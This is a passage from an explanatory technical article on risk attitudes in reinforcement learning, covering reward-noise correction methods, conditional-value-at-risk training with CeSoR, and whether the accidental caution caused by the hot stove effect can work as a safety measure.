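Chen and colleagues' method addresses errors that change which action has the highest average reward. It divides the range of rewards into intervals and trains a network to predict how likely each interval is in a given situation. It then shifts every observed reward into the most likely interval. This works if the true interval remains the most common one despite the errors. In tests of 48 combinations of robot, number of intervals and error rate, the method was best or within 5% of the best in 44. The strongest earlier method achieved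 this in 11. With other kinds of noise, such as normally distributed errors, the advantage was smaller. Their method met the same standard in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 7 for reward estimation.

If the variation in reward is real, using the most likely interval can turn a risk-neutral agent into one that chooses by the most likely reward (the mode). In the running example, the most likely reward of the risky option is 0. Unless the network can detect a win from the next state, the method treats a win of 100 as an error and moves it down to the interval that contains 0. With ten or more intervals, the agent then values the risky option at 1 or less and takes the sure 5, however much data it has.

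*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) corrects the average instead. If the error rates are known, it replaces each observed reward with a surrogate so that the errors cancel on average. Suppose a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones. The method then replaces a pass with 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a fail with −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. Correct answers earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. But the standard deviation of a correct answer's reward rises from 0.40 to 0.57, so removing the bias adds noise, which can strengthen a hot stove effect. If the error rates differ between situations, the method needs a separate set of rates for each.

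These repairs cannot supply experience the agent never had. If an agent draws a 0 on its first try of the risky option, a reward network trained on that one draw also predicts 0, and the agent still avoids the option. In a simple bandit, reward estimation mainly makes an agent with a constant learning rate behave like one that averages all its rewards. Averaging would probably prevent the permanent loss on the broken-armed bandit once the agent had enough data, but agents that average still favour the safe option when the means are equal.

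Nor can averaging remove a frozen error or restore the differences between rewards that clipping discards.

### Setting an attitude on purpose

For developers who want a cautious agent, it is safest to remove the accidental attitude first, because it adds to whatever they set. A softmax agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 0.5 already behaves as though its objective subtracted about 0.013 times the variance. If its developer subtracts another 0.01 times the variance from each estimate, the agent will behave as though the total penalty were about 0.023 times the variance.

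The objective determines what the agent is cautious about. A variance penalty counts surprisingly good outcomes against an option as much as surprisingly bad ones. In the running example, the penalty falls on the risky option only because it sometimes yields 100. Conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst outcomes, does not depend on how good the other outcomes are, so it suits tasks where the main worry is a rare disaster.

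The usual way to train for conditional value at risk is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst few per cent and adjust the policy to improve those. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can prevent the agent from learning the cautious strategy at all, a problem they call "blindness to success".

In the main example, an agent crosses a maze to a target worth 16 points and loses a point for every step, up to 32. A shortcut leads through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes a random number of points, with a mean of 32. The shortcut has the higher average return. But in the worst 5% of trips through the zone, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so an agent that cares about the worst 5% of outcomes should take the long way round.

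The standard method failed to learn this. During training, the agent took the long way in up to half of its episodes, but these were never among the worst 5%, so they did not affect the updates. In most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst episodes and scored exactly −32 in each. Because the update depends on differences among these returns, the policy did not change. Larger batches do not help. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of all episodes share the same lowest return, an agent trained on the worst 5% in batches of 400 has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of its policy changing within a million updates.

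Agents showing the hot stove effect lack good experiences with the option they avoid, but this agent had plenty of successful episodes, which the training method discarded.

Greenberg and colleagues' solution, CeSoR, has two parts. Training begins with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones over the first 80% of the run. Meanwhile, the program generates difficult conditions more often, such as a guard who is usually present and expensive. With both parts, the agent learned to take the long way round. With only the difficult conditions, it still never learned from its successes, and with only the gradual narrowing, it learned to take the short cut.

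In a driving simulation, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. CeSoR reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of drives by 28% compared with the other methods, and it avoided the rare collisions that the risk-neutral agent had. The standard risk-averse method did worse than the risk-neutral one even on the worst 1% of drives, which it was meant to improve. In a third task, assigning servers to user requests, the standard method kept eight servers running all the time, while CeSoR used five and added more when demand rose.

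The method needs some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but harder elsewhere. It also applies only to policy gradient methods, although Greenberg and colleagues found similar failures in agents that learn whole distributions of returns.

In 2026, Kang and Kwon extended explicit risk objectives to fixed logs of data with a variance-averse rule, and Dhoot and colleagues extended them to language models through training. Those language models did not stay cautious when the form of the question changed, so a developer who sets an explicit objective still has to test whether the finished policy follows it.

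### Can accidental caution serve as a safeguard?

If ordinary training already makes agents tend to avoid options with variable rewards, a developer might hope to get some safety without extra work. The effect can be strong, and with little exploration it can last longer than any realistic training run.

The agent's caution depends on settings that developers change for other reasons. More exploration, a larger optimism bonus or a lower learning rate weakens it, and if rewards are clipped or compressed, changing the unit of reward can remove it. A developer trying to speed up training could remove this safeguard without noticing.

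Someone who deploys a single ε-greedy agent cannot count on it being cautious, because luck leads some of these agents to favour the risky action.

The agent's caution is a response to variation in the reward signal, which may have little to do with danger. The agent may avoid a harmless option because a faulty meter makes its rewards noisy, or favour a dangerous option because its rewards look steady.

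Accidental caution is least reliable against rare disasters. Suppose an option usually gives a reward of 6 but loses 1,000 one time in a hundred, for a mean of about −4. After 50 tries, 61% of agents have not seen the loss and prefer this option to a sure 5. The hot stove effect protects an agent only after the loss has happened, which is too late if the loss is a crash. Huber losses and division by the group's standard deviation can make the problem worse, because both reduce the influence of rare losses. The same mechanisms that make an agent refuse a good gamble in the running example would lead it to accept this bad one.

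Other people can read an explicit objective, question it and test the agent against it. Accidental caution may still be useful in an existing system. For example, it may keep a robot away from a part of the building where it sometimes falls, which makes its rewards vary. A developer who plans to remove the caution should therefore first check which dangerous options the agent has been avoiding, then replace the caution with an explicit penalty or a fixed restriction.
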